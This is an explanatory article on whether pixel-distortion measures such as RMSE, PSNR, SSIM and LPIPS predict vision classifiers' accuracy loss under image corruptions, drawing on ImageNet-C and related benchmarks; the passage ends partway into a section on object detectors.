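# Image corruptions compared by pixel distortion and by accuracy loss in vision classifiers

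## How pixel distortion and accuracy loss are measured

An image classifier is a program that gives a digital picture one label from a fixed list, such as "toucan" or "pelican". Current classifiers are neural networks, long chains of simple arithmetic whose settings are learned from labelled pictures. An image corruption is a change to a picture, such as noise, blur, fog or heavy compression, that no adversary has chosen and that normally leaves the correct label unchanged. For example, a classifier that correctly labels a toucan in clear air may label it "pelican" in fog.

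Researchers measure image corruption in two ways. Pixel distortion is the size of the pixel-by-pixel difference between the corrupted image and the clean one. Accuracy loss is how many more mistakes a classifier makes on corrupted images than on clean ones. Pixel distortion is much easier to compute because it needs neither a classifier nor labels, so it would be convenient to use it as a proxy for accuracy loss. Whether that works depends largely on what each measure includes.

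### Accuracy loss

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, wrote the definitions down formally. A classifier $f$ turns a picture $x$ into a label $f(x)$. Its accuracy is the probability that this label matches the correct one, $P(f(x)=y)$, which in practice means the share of test pictures it gets right. A corruption is a function $c$ that turns the clean picture into a damaged one, $c(x)$. The accuracy loss for that corruption is then

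$$\text{accuracy loss} = P(f(x)=y) - P(f(c(x))=y).$$

For an overall score, Hendrycks and Dietterich average accuracy on corrupted images over many corruptions, weighting each corruption by how often it occurs. Adversarial robustness, a better-known related measure, is the worst-case accuracy after someone has searched among small changes for the one that hurts a particular classifier most.

In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021) trained a ResNet-18, a fairly small standard network, on CIFAR-10, which contains 32×32-pixel pictures in ten classes. The network classified 95.1% of clean test pictures correctly and 74.6% of corrupted ones, averaged over fifteen corruptions, an accuracy loss of 20.5 percentage points. On 224×224-pixel photographs from a hundred classes of ImageNet, a much larger collection, the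 same design's accuracy fell from 86.6% on clean pictures to 47.5% on corrupted ones, a loss of 39.1 points.

Benchmarks usually apply each corruption at several numbered severity levels. ImageNet-C, Hendrycks and Dietterich's set of corrupted ImageNet photographs, uses levels 1 to 5. Each level is a setting in the program that corrupts the images. In *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) measured pixel distortion and found that the same level number can correspond to very different amounts of it, even within one benchmark.

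The assumption that a corrupted image keeps its label is also weaker at the highest severity level. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark on steering the internal representations of image models, leaves out level 5 of ImageNet-C because the corruption often hides the object. Accuracy loss counts a miss on such an image like any other, though it is odd to blame the classifier for missing an object that nobody could find.

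### Four pixel measures that carry the same information

To a computer, a colour picture is a list of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue), each running from 0 to 255. Call the length of the list $N$. For a 224×224 picture $N$ is 150,528. Write $x_i$ for the clean values and $\tilde{x}_i$ for the corrupted ones. The mean squared error is

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(x_i-\tilde{x}_i)^2,$$

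and the other three measures follow from it:

$$\text{RMSE}=\sqrt{\text{MSE}}, \qquad \text{PSNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{L^2}{\text{MSE}}=20\log_{10}\frac{L}{\text{RMSE}}, \qquad L_2=\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{N}(x_i-\tilde{x}_i)^2}=\text{RMSE}\cdot\sqrt{N}.$$

Here $L$ is the largest value a pixel can take. RMSE (root mean square error) is the easiest to read because it is in the same units as the pixels. PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio) expresses RMSE in decibels. A higher PSNR means less distortion, and doubling the RMSE lowers the PSNR by about 6 dB. Wang and Bovik (2009) note in *Mean Squared Error* that PSNR adds nothing to MSE unless the pictures have different pixel ranges. The $L_2$ distance is the straight-line distance between two pictures treated as points in $N$-dimensional space.

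Many papers divide all pixel values by 255 first, so that they run from 0 to 1. RMSE and $L_2$ then shrink by a factor of 255 and MSE by a factor of 65,025. PSNR stays put, because $L$ shrinks too. For an RMSE of 30 the conversions come out like this:

| Measure | Pixels from 0 to 255 | Pixels from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| RMSE | 30 | 0.118 |
| MSE | 900 | 0.0138 |
| PSNR | 18.6 dB | 18.6 dB |
| $L_2$, 32×32 colour picture | 1,663 | 6.52 |
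| $L_2$, 224×224 colour picture | 11,639 | 45.6 |

The last two rows can mislead readers who compare papers, because the same $L_2$ distance means less distortion per pixel in a larger image. An $L_2$ distance of 6.52 heavily distorts a CIFAR-10 picture, but on a 224×224 photograph it is an RMSE of only 4.3 on the 0–255 scale.

The four measures are interchangeable for a single picture, but a ranking of corruptions by average distortion over a test set can depend on which measure is averaged. For example, if one picture has an RMSE of 10 and another has an RMSE of 50, their mean RMSE is 30, which corresponds to a PSNR of 18.6 dB. Averaging their PSNR values gives 21.1 dB, while averaging their MSE values and then converting to PSNR gives 17.0 dB.

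### Three pictures with an RMSE of 30

As an example, we corrupt one 224×224 photograph in three ways. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that no pixel value is clipped at 0 or 255.

- **A brightness shift.** Add 30 to every value. Each squared difference is 900, so the MSE is 900.
- **Random noise.** Add to every value its own random number, drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 30. The squared differences now vary wildly, but their average is again 900, give or take a sliver.
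- **A patch.** Paste a plain square of about 50×50 pixels over the picture. It covers 5% of the pixels and leaves the other 95% alone. If the root-mean-square difference between the patch and the content underneath is about 134, the MSE is 0.05 × 134² ≈ 900.

All three pictures have an RMSE of 30, a PSNR of 18.6 dB and an $L_2$ distance of about 11,639, so it is impossible to tell from these values which picture is which. There is also no reason to expect the pictures to cause equal accuracy loss, since the shift keeps every edge in the scene, the noise adds grain to all of it and the patch removes part of it.

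Wang and Bovik attribute this insensitivity to what the formula leaves out. The MSE does not depend on where pixels are, so shuffling the clean and damaged pictures in the same way leaves it unchanged. It also does not depend on how each error relates to the underlying image content, and squaring removes the error's sign. They show the effect of sign with two images that both have an MSE of 400. One has the same constant added to every pixel, which only brightens it. The other uses the same constant but flips its sign at random from pixel to pixel, which produces harsh speckle.

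All pictures at a given RMSE from the clean one lie on a sphere around it. RMSE determines the radius of the sphere but not the direction from the clean picture. Kireev and colleagues use the fact that, with so many dimensions, noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ almost always lands very close to the sphere of radius $\sigma\sqrt{N}$. The brightness shift is one particular point on that sphere, and each draw of the noise is roughly a random point on it.

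### SSIM: comparing local structure

Image engineers knew that MSE agreed poorly with what people see long before neural networks were tested on corruptions such as fog. Wang, Bovik and colleagues (2004), in *Image Quality Assessment*, proposed structural similarity (SSIM), on the hypothesis that human vision is adapted to pick out the structure of a scene. SSIM is computed window by window, usually on a greyscale version of the picture.

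Lay a small window, 11×11 pixels with the centre weighted most heavily, over the same spot in both pictures. Inside it, compute the mean of each picture ($\mu_x$, $\mu_{\tilde x}$), the standard deviation of each ($\sigma_x$, $\sigma_{\tilde x}$) and the covariance between them ($\sigma_{x\tilde x}$), which is large when the two go up and down together. Three comparisons follow, for brightness, contrast and pattern:

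$$l=\frac{2\mu_x\mu_{\tilde x}+C_1}{\mu_x^2+\mu_{\tilde x}^2+C_1},\qquad c=\frac{2\sigma_x\sigma_{\tilde x}+C_2}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_{\tilde x}^2+C_2},\qquad s=\frac{\sigma_{x\tilde x}+C_3}{\sigma_x\sigma_{\tilde x}+C_3}.$$

The SSIM of a window is the product of these three terms, and the SSIM of the whole picture is the average over all windows as the window slides across it. Identical pictures score 1, and the score cannot fall below −1. The constants only keep the fractions stable when a window is nearly black or nearly flat. *Subjective and Objective Quality Assessment of Image* (Mohammadi, Ebrahimi-Moghadam and Shirani, 2014) lists the usual values, which for 0–255 pixels are $C_1\approx6.5$, $C_2\approx58.5$ and $C_3=C_2/2$.

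The brightness-shifted picture has an SSIM score of about 0.98. If the shift moves the mean of a mid-grey window from 120 to 150, for example, the brightness term is 0.976 and the contrast and structure terms stay at exactly 1. Noise leaves the means roughly unchanged but disrupts the pattern within each window, which lowers the score more in smooth areas than in busy ones. The score is about 0.78 in a window of foliage with a standard deviation of 40, and about 0.11 in a window of sky with a standard deviation of 5. For the picture with the patch, some 92% of windows don't overlap the patch and score 1, so the average stays near 0.92 even if all the others score 0.

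SSIM can therefore distinguish between images that have the same RMSE. Wang and Bovik altered a photograph of Einstein in several ways, each producing an MSE of about 309. SSIM was 0.987 for a brightness shift, 0.641 for blur and 0.576 for Gaussian noise. But SSIM can also be low when visible quality has hardly changed. When they moved the photograph slightly sideways, SSIM fell to 0.404, lower than for the noisy version, and the MSE was 871 (an RMSE of 29.5).

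### LPIPS: comparing what a network computes

LPIPS, short for learned perceptual image patch similarity, swaps the hand-written formula for the insides of a neural network. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, introduced it, partly because blur changes a picture a great deal to the eye and only a little in $L_2$ distance. The steps are these:

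1. Feed both pictures into an existing network, typically one that its makers trained to classify ImageNet photographs.
2. At several layers $l$, read off the activations. At each position $(h,w)$ of a layer these form a list of numbers, one per "channel", which record how strongly various learned patterns are present there.
3. Rescale each list to length 1, giving $\hat{y}^l_{hw}$ for the clean picture and $\hat{z}^l_{hw}$ for the corrupted one.
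4. Subtract one list from the other, multiply each channel by a weight $w_l$, and take the squared length of the result.
5. Average over positions and add up the layers:

$$\text{LPIPS}(x,\tilde{x})=\sum_l\frac{1}{H_lW_l}\sum_{h,w}\left\|\,w_l\odot(\hat{y}^l_{hw}-\hat{z}^l_{hw})\right\|_2^2.$$

A distance of zero means no difference, and higher values mean the images are further apart. Zhang and colleagues collected 484,000 human judgments on 64×64 patches, most of them about which of two damaged versions looked closer to the original, and fitted the weights to those choices. Even before fitting, distances from three standard classification networks agreed with the human choices 67% to 69% of the time, against 63.2% for $L_2$ and 63.1% for SSIM. People agreed with one another 73.9% of the time, so the networks closed roughly half of the gap between $L_2$ and human agreement.

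Using LPIPS to predict a classifier's mistakes is somewhat circular, because LPIPS normally measures distance using the features of a network that was trained to classify images, like the model being tested. This may well make LPIPS a better predictor than RMSE, but it also makes it less independent of the model.

Whether a patch covers a toucan or the leaves behind it can make a large difference to a classifier's accuracy. *Benchmarking Image Similarity Metrics for Novel View Synthesis Applications* (2025) compares damage to the foreground with damage to the background and reports that PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS scores barely differ between the two, and that they depend mostly on the size of the damaged area.

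### With and without the clean picture

Every measure so far is full-reference, meaning that it compares the damaged picture with the clean one. Benchmark makers have the clean picture because they add the damage themselves, but a photograph taken in real fog has no clean version. No-reference measures work from the damaged picture alone. A very simple one is total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so noise raises it and blur lowers it. Others are statistical models or neural networks. Mohammadi and colleagues also describe reduced-reference measures, which compare the damaged picture with a few features of the clean one.

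The no-reference task is harder because a low-contrast picture may be a degraded photograph or a good photograph of mist. Drenkow and Unberath (2025), in *A Causal Framework for Aligning Image Quality Metrics and Deep Neural Network Robustness*, point out that designers have conventionally calibrated both kinds of score against human opinions of quality. The people who gave those opinions did not have to identify what was in the picture, which is the classifier's task.

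### Three questions inside one

The claim that distortion predicts accuracy has several versions. In *Data Quality Matters*, Steinhauser, Reis and colleagues (2025) studied an object detector and a segmentation model on driving scenes, not classifiers. They expressed the hypothesis as an equation in which the change in performance is a function of the deviation between the reference image and the modified one, $\Delta P = f(\Delta(I_r, I_d))$. Read literally, this is a very strong claim, because if one function covers all corruptions, any two with equal distortion must cause equal loss. Becker and colleagues report PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS only to describe how strong a corruption is, without claiming that these metrics predict task performance. Three weaker claims lie between these positions, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

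Whether accuracy loss rises with distortion is least demanding to test within one corruption type, because a single severity setting affects both. Adding more noise, for example, raises the RMSE and usually the number of mistakes.

Pixel distortion is useful for comparing different types of corruption only if it ranks them in the same order as accuracy loss. For example, if fog has a higher RMSE than noise, fog should also reduce accuracy more.

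Accuracy is measured over a set of images, but on any single image the classifier is either right or wrong. A system that has to decide whether to rely on its camera at a given moment needs to know whether distortion predicts failure on the current image.

Pooling corruption types can reverse the relation between distortion and accuracy loss. Suppose, in a hypothetical example, that noise at RMSE 10, 20 and 30 lowers a classifier's accuracy by 15, 35 and 60 points, while brightening at RMSE 40, 60 and 90 lowers it by 1, 4 and 10 points. Within each type, loss rises with distortion. Across all six results, however, the correlation is negative, because every brightened set has more distortion and less loss than any noisy set.

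Researchers put numbers on such relations with correlation coefficients. Pearson's coefficient measures how close the points lie to a straight line:

$$r=\frac{\sum_i(a_i-\bar a)(b_i-\bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_i(a_i-\bar a)^2}\sqrt{\sum_i(b_i-\bar b)^2}}.$$

Pearson's correlation coefficient runs from −1, when the points lie exactly on a falling line, to 1, when they lie exactly on a rising line, and one or two stray points can change it a lot. A rank correlation uses only the order of the values. Spearman's version replaces each value with its place in the sorted list and then applies the same formula. Kendall's is the share of pairs of points that the two quantities put in the same order, minus the share that they put in opposite orders. In the invented data, Spearman's coefficient is 1 within noise and within brightening, but −0.54 for all six points together.

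The choice of correlation coefficient can change how two distortion measures compare. *Evaluation of surrogate measures of insulin sensitivity* (Rudvik and Månsson, 2018) shows this for cheap blood indices that stand in for an expensive laboratory procedure. If one index is a rescaling of another that preserves or exactly reverses the order, their rank correlations agree apart from the sign, but Pearson's coefficient can also differ in size. RMSE and PSNR are related in this way. For the six invented points, Spearman's coefficient is −0.54 with RMSE and +0.54 with PSNR, while Pearson's is −0.42 with RMSE and +0.32 with PSNR. So if a paper finds PSNR "more predictive" than RMSE on the same images, the difference reflects the shape of the curve rather than anything about the images.

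Rudvik and Månsson also warn that a wider range of measurements generally raises a correlation. A study that includes everything from barely visible grain to almost complete destruction of the image will tend to report a higher correlation than one limited to moderate damage, even if the proxy is no better at telling two moderately damaged images apart.

The usual measure for single pictures is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). It is the probability that a randomly chosen picture the classifier got wrong has higher distortion than a randomly chosen picture it got right, with ties counting as half. Perfect separation gives 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. Drenkow and Unberath use both kinds of test on no-reference scores. They correlate average quality with average accuracy over 75 conditions (fifteen corruptions at five levels each), and they also fit a simple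 statistical model that predicts whether the classifier was right on each picture.

The noisy picture at RMSE 30 illustrates why the separation matters. Each picture receives 150,528 random numbers, so their average varies little by chance, and nearly every photograph with this noise has an RMSE between 29.9 and 30.1. The exceptions are very dark or very bright photographs, where values hit the limits. If a classifier gets 60% of the photographs right, the other 40% have practically the same RMSE, so the AUC of RMSE within this condition would be close to 0.5. If a test that pools several noise levels gives a higher AUC, the increase comes almost entirely from differences between the levels.

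## ImageNet-C: severity levels set by the benchmark's designers

Much of the evidence about corruptions and accuracy comes from ImageNet-C, or from benchmarks that run its programs on other pictures. Hendrycks and Dietterich made it by damaging the 50,000 validation photographs of ImageNet with 15 corruptions, which they sorted into four groups:

- **Noise:** Gaussian noise, shot noise (the grain that comes from counting too little light) and impulse noise (stray pixels of the wrong colour).
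- **Blur:** defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom.
- **Weather:** snow, frost, fog and brightness.
- **Digital:** contrast, elastic transformation (which stretches or squeezes small regions), pixelation and JPEG compression.

With five severity levels for each corruption, that makes 75 test sets and 3.75 million pictures.

### What a level number sets

For five of the corruptions, the settings in the benchmark's public code are these:

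| Corruption | Setting | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | Standard deviation, pixels from 0 to 1 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Defocus blur | Radius of the blurring disc, in pixels | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Brightness | Amount added to each pixel's brightness, from 0 to 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Pixelation | Width of the shrunken picture, as a share of the original | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.25 |
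| JPEG | Compression quality (lower is worse) | 25 | 18 | 15 | 10 | 7 |

The five scales have no common unit, and their steps are spaced differently. At each step, brightness rises by the same amount, while the noise grows by a factor of nearly 1.5.

Hendrycks and Dietterich say little about how they chose the settings for each severity level. They give each corruption five levels because real corruptions vary in intensity, and they describe the range as "negligible to pulverizing". They don't mention a target RMSE, a target accuracy or a panel of human viewers. Fog and noise at level 3 therefore share a number because each is the middle setting on its own list.

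Hendrycks and Dietterich saved the released images as lightly compressed JPEGs, so an image with Gaussian noise also has a little compression damage, and its RMSE includes both.

### Dividing by AlexNet's errors

Some corruptions are much harder than others, and Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted to make error rates more comparable before averaging them. They did it by dividing by the errors of AlexNet, a network from 2012. Let $E^f_{s,c}$ be the share of pictures that classifier $f$ gets wrong under corruption $c$ at level $s$. The corruption error (CE) and its mean over the 15 corruptions (mCE) are

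$$\text{CE}^f_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}},\qquad \text{mCE}^f=\frac{1}{15}\sum_{c}\text{CE}^f_c.$$

Both are usually written as percentages, so AlexNet scores 100 by definition. A second score, the relative corruption error, first subtracts each network's error on clean pictures:

$$\text{Relative CE}^f_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E^f_{s,c}-E^f_{\text{clean}}\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}-E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\right)}.$$

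This is the classifier's accuracy loss divided by AlexNet's, and its average over corruptions is the relative mCE.

The table below lists errors for AlexNet and ResNet-50. ResNet-50 is a larger version of ResNet-18 and was the standard test network for years. The last column is calculated from the published scores and ResNet-50's 23.9% error on clean pictures. All values are averages over the five severity levels.

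| Corruption | AlexNet error (%) | ResNet-50 CE | ResNet-50 accuracy loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 88.6 | 80 | 47 |
| Shot noise | 89.4 | 82 | 49 |
| Impulse noise | 92.3 | 83 | 52 |
| Defocus blur | 82.0 | 75 | 37 |
| Glass blur | 82.6 | 89 | 49 |
| Motion blur | 78.6 | 78 | 38 |
| Zoom blur | 79.8 | 80 | 40 |
| Snow | 86.7 | 78 | 44 |
| Frost | 82.7 | 75 | 38 |
| Fog | 81.9 | 66 | 30 |
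| Brightness | 56.5 | 57 | 8 |
| Contrast | 85.3 | 71 | 37 |
| Elastic | 64.6 | 85 | 31 |
| Pixelation | 71.8 | 77 | 31 |
| JPEG | 60.7 | 77 | 23 |

ResNet-50 misclassified about 76.3% of the images with impulse noise, and AlexNet misclassified 92.3%, so ResNet-50's CE is 83 (76.3 / 92.3). ResNet-50 misclassified only about 54.7% of the images with the elastic transformation, but AlexNet also did better on those, misclassifying 64.6%, so the CE is 85 (54.7 / 64.6). The elastic transformation therefore scores slightly worse than impulse noise, although it lowers ResNet-50's accuracy by 31 points and impulse noise lowers it by 52. Because of this difference, comparing RMSE with corruption error does not test whether RMSE predicts accuracy loss.

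None of these formulas uses a pixel measure. The division adjusts for difficulty, measured by how often one old network failed. Hendrycks and Dietterich wrote that any baseline would do, even one that is always wrong, which would make the CE the plain error rate. But the choice of baseline affects how much weight each corruption gets. With this baseline, reducing the error rate by ten percentage points lowers the CE by about 18 for brightness and about 11 for impulse noise.

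The label "mCE" is also ambiguous. Chen, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *VITA*, use it for the average error on CIFAR-10-C without dividing by AlexNet's error. CIFAR-10-C applies the same 15 corruptions to small images.

### The constant classifier's perfect score

Relative mCE can give a useless classifier a perfect score. ImageNet has a thousand classes, so a program that labels every picture "toucan" is wrong 99.9% of the time, whether the pictures are clean or corrupted. Corruption doesn't lower its accuracy, so its relative mCE is 0, the same as a perfectly robust classifier's. Its ordinary mCE would be about 129, which reflects how poor it is. Plain accuracy loss has the same flaw as relative mCE, so it should be reported alongside clean accuracy.

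A milder version of the problem affects real networks. ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7 but a relative mCE of 105.0. It makes far fewer mistakes than AlexNet on corrupted pictures, but corruption lowers its accuracy slightly more, by an average of 37 points against AlexNet's 35. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness in itself had barely changed between the two. That may slightly understate ResNet-50's improvement, because AlexNet started at 56.5% accuracy and was down to 7.7% under impulse noise, so its accuracy could not fall much further.

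### Which corruptions are hard

The three kinds of noise and glass blur reduce ResNet-50's accuracy the most, by 47 to 52 points, while brightness has little effect. The sizes of the pixel changes don't follow that order. Before clipping, Gaussian noise at levels 1 to 5 has an RMSE of about 20, 31, 46, 66 and 97 on the 0–255 scale, while the brightness corruption moves a mid-grey pixel by about 26, 51, 77, 102 and 128. Brightening therefore changes a mid-grey area more than Gaussian noise does at every level, but reduces accuracy only about a sixth as much. The mismatch is less extreme in whole photographs, because bright pixels soon reach the maximum of 255 and the weaker colour channels of a vivid pixel move less.

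Averages over levels also don't show how steeply accuracy falls as severity increases. *RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) reports 18.0% accuracy for ResNet-50 on all 15 corruptions at level 5, compared with about 39% averaged over all five levels and 76% on clean images.

Newer models do much better, though the levels still bite. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) gives figures by level for three families of models. CLIP, from OpenAI, learned by matching pictures from the web to their captions, and SigLIP is a later model of the same kind from Google. DINOv2, from Meta, learned from pictures without captions or labels. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* treats corruption as an attack and reports how often, in percent, the attack makes the model fail, which is close to accuracy loss but not identical to it:

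| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (OpenAI) | 12.8 | 23.1 | 32.8 | 47.0 | 62.4 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 (OpenAI) | 8.7 | 15.6 | 21.9 | 32.1 | 45.5 |
| SigLIP SO400M | 7.7 | 14.4 | 20.9 | 31.3 | 44.7 |
| DINOv2, small | 9.2 | 17.2 | 24.9 | 37.0 | 53.3 |
| DINOv2, giant | 3.3 | 6.1 | 7.9 | 11.7 | 19.0 |

Every model fails more often at each higher level, so the designers' numbering correctly orders the levels by average difficulty. It doesn't measure how hard each level is, since the largest DINOv2 model fails less often at level 5 than the smaller of the two CLIP models does at level 2.

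Severity levels are also poorly matched across corruptions, even between two kinds of blur. Averaged over the five levels, ResNet-50 loses 49 points of accuracy to glass blur and 37 to defocus blur. Researchers who want a hard test often use the highest level. For example, *Bridging CLIP with DINO* (2026), which adapts CLIP to corrupted images at test time, uses level 5 by default.

### Training can reverse the order

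The strongest evidence against a fixed ranking of corruptions comes from keeping the network design and the test pictures and changing only the training. Chen and colleagues compared ResNet-50 networks trained in different ways. One of them had learned from pictures with adversarial noise, meaning noise that a second program had learned to make as harmful as possible. The errors below follow from Chen and colleagues' corruption errors and AlexNet's averages:

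| ResNet-50 training | Clean error (%) | Error with Gaussian noise (%) | Error with zoom blur (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23.9 | 70 | 64 |
| Adversarial noise | 23.9 | 35 | 61 |

Gaussian noise reduces accuracy more than zoom blur in a network with standard training. After noise training, it reduces accuracy far less than zoom blur, while accuracy on clean pictures is unchanged. RMSE depends only on the pictures, so it gives the same order for both networks, which is wrong for one of them.

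Chen and colleagues' own method trains on a wider mix of altered pictures that excludes the 15 test corruptions. With this method, glass blur and snow are the hardest corruptions, at about 50% and 49% error, and the error on Gaussian noise falls to 35%.

In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) looked for a rule behind such shifts. They studied data augmentation, the common practice of training on altered copies of pictures. They suspected that an augmentation helps against a corruption when the two resemble each other, even if they are different operations. For example, overlaying shifted copies of a picture looks rather like motion blur.

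To test this they needed a distance between two kinds of alteration. They passed pictures through a trained network before and after an alteration $t$, read off the features in its last hidden layer, and averaged the change:

$$f(t)=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\hat f(t(x))-\hat f(x)\right].$$

The minimal sample distance between an augmentation scheme and a corruption is then the distance from the corruption's average to the closest of many sampled augmentations:

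$$d_{\text{MSD}}=\min_{a\in A}\left\|f(a)-\mathbb{E}_c[f(c)]\right\|.$$

The measure uses the closest sample rather than the average because networks seem to learn from rare examples. In a trial that trained on a mix of impulse noise and motion blur, error on impulse noise stayed low until the share of impulse noise in the mix was almost zero.

Mintun and colleagues then trained networks on CIFAR-10 with 512 combinations of nine basic augmentations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, the Spearman correlation between the error and the distance from the corruption to the training data was above 0.6. It reached 0.90 for impulse noise but was only 0.27 for brightness, 0.33 for JPEG and 0.35 for pixelation. This distance often predicts error and, unlike the distance from the clean picture to the corrupted one, it depends on the training data. How difficult a corruption is therefore depends partly on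 the model.

A good score on ImageNet-C may partly reflect training that happened to resemble ImageNet-C. Mintun and colleagues tested this by building a second benchmark, ImageNet-C-bar. They wrote 30 new corruptions, including warps, colour distortions and obscuring patterns, and kept the ten least like the old ones in feature space. They too matched difficulty by a network's accuracy and used no pixel measure, choosing severities so that an ordinary ResNet-50 would make about as many errors on the new set (57.7%) as on the old (58.1%).

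Networks trained with special augmentation did worse on ImageNet-C-bar than on ImageNet-C. Patch Gaussian, which adds noise inside square patches, had cut the error on ImageNet-C by nearly nine points, to 49.3%. On ImageNet-C-bar its error was 56.6%, only about a point lower than with no special augmentation. The error of a combination of two broader methods, DeepAugment and AugMix, rose from 41.0% to 48.3%, so it kept more than half of its advantage. Five models that did not rely mainly on augmentation did not consistently do worse, which makes it unlikely that the new corruptions are simply harder.

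In an earlier version of their paper, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), Hendrycks and Dietterich ruled out training on any of the 75 test conditions. In the 2019 version, they discourage it and ask researchers to disclose it. Neither rule covers augmentations that only resemble a test corruption. In the 2018 version, they also warn that results on 32×32 images, the size used in CIFAR-10, do not predict robustness on larger ones.

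### CCC: holding one network's accuracy constant

Press and colleagues study networks that keep adapting while in use, and they needed a long stream of corrupted images whose difficulty stays steady. Level 5 of ImageNet-C doesn't provide this, because a network's accuracy shifts sharply whenever the corruption changes.

Their benchmark, Continuously Changing Corruptions (CCC), sets difficulty directly by accuracy:

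1. Divide the ImageNet-C scale more finely, from 0 to 5 in steps of 0.25, by interpolating the settings.
2. Apply two corruptions to each picture, one after the other, each at its own severity.
3. Run an ordinary ResNet-50 on 5,000 pictures for every such combination and record its accuracy. This took more than 463 million corrupted pictures.
4. Choose a target accuracy: 34% for the easy version, 17% for the medium one and 2% for the hard one.
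5. Move gradually from one corruption to the next, lowering one severity or raising the other by 0.25 at a time, and always take the step that keeps ResNet-50 closest to the target.

Press and colleagues mention AlexNet's role in ImageNet-C and call it less relevant today, but they also measure difficulty with a single network, though a newer one. Their measure carries over in part to vision transformers, a different family of networks, whose accuracy is also fairly stable along the stream but at a different level. On the medium version, a ViT-B/16 transformer gets 42.0% without any adjustment, while ResNet-50 gets 17.3%. The medium version is still in use, for example in *RDumb++* (2026), again with ResNet-50.

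CCC is a large collection of corruptions that reduce one network's accuracy by nearly the same amount. If RMSE predicted that network's accuracy loss across corruption types, RMSE would also stay nearly constant along each stream. Press and colleagues had no reason to measure RMSE, and nothing in their procedure keeps it constant.

### LAION-C: corruptions that are rare on the web

ImageNet-C was meant to test networks on corruptions they had not seen in training. That made sense when the training set was ImageNet, which is mostly clean photographs. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that it no longer does for models trained on billions of web images, because many of those images are blurred, noisy or over-compressed. They searched LAION-400M, a public collection of web images, and easily found close matches to the ImageNet-C corruptions. A high score may therefore reflect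 familiarity with the corruptions rather than robustness.

They also found that the old benchmark no longer distinguished between strong models. On a simplified version with 16 broad classes, average accuracy stayed near or above 60% even at the highest severity levels, and scores levelled off among the stronger models.

Their replacement has six deliberately artificial corruptions, again at five levels. One rebuilds the photograph as a mosaic of other pictures, and another redraws it in short vertical lines. The others shift blocks of the picture sideways, cover it with geometric shapes, paste stickers over it, or brighten and darken it in a checkerboard pattern. This time the designers follow a stated rule for severity, which is again based on performance. Li and colleagues tuned the top level until either people or a mid-sized vision transformer could only guess, and spaced the other levels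 so that accuracy falls gradually.

A large pixel change can cause only a small loss of accuracy, as the checkerboard shows. At level 3, it shifts the brightness of each square up or down by 100 to 125 out of 255, yet the accuracy of a large CLIP-trained transformer falls only from 99.8% on the clean pictures to 95.1%. The same model scores 35.8% on level 3 of the mosaic, which replaces each tile with a picture of similar average colour. Accuracy on the checkerboard also varies widely between models. Averaged over all levels, a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet scores 23.4%, while another CLIP-trained transformer scores 98.6%.

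To test whether the hardest pictures contained enough information to be classified, Li and colleagues trained the first of those transformers further on pictures with the same six corruptions. Its accuracy at level 5 rose from 19.4% to 90.0% on vertical lines and from 47.1% to 93.4% on shifted blocks. Li and colleagues advise against such training as a route to robustness because it defeats the purpose of the test. The test pictures were the same before and after the training, so every full-reference measure with a fixed formula, including RMSE and SSIM, would have given them the same scores.

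## Object detectors: RMSE on PASCAL-C and measured severity on COCO

Some of the most direct comparisons of pixel distortion with model performance use object detectors rather than classifiers. A detector must draw a box around every object of the kinds it knows and name each one. In *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019), Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues plotted a detector's performance against RMSE. Becker and colleagues measured the distortion at every severity level of 59 corruption functions and ran several detectors on the corrupted images.

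These results apply only partly to classifiers. Most detectors contain a network first trained to classify ImageNet photographs, so much of what disturbs a classifier will also disturb a detector. But detectors can also make errors that classifiers can't, such as misplacing a box, reporting an object that isn't there or missing a small one in the background. Blur and pixelation wipe out small objects first, so they may well reduce a detector's accuracy more than a classifier's.

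Detectors are also scored differently. A reported box counts as correct if its label is right and it overlaps the annotated box closely enough. Overlap is measured by intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. To compute average precision (AP), the detector's boxes are ranked by its confidence in them. At each step down the list, precision is the share of boxes so far that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects found so far. AP is the area under the curve of precision against recall, usually averaged over the kinds of object, and runs from 0 to 100.

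### Faster R-CNN on PASCAL-C

Michaelis and colleagues applied the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions, at all five levels, to three annotated image datasets. PASCAL VOC and COCO contain everyday photographs, with 20 and 80 kinds of object respectively, and Cityscapes contains street scenes. The original code was written for square colour images of fixed sizes, so the researchers rewrote the motion blur and resized the frost images, among other changes. The corruptions therefore have the same names as in ImageNet-C but are not exactly the same operations.

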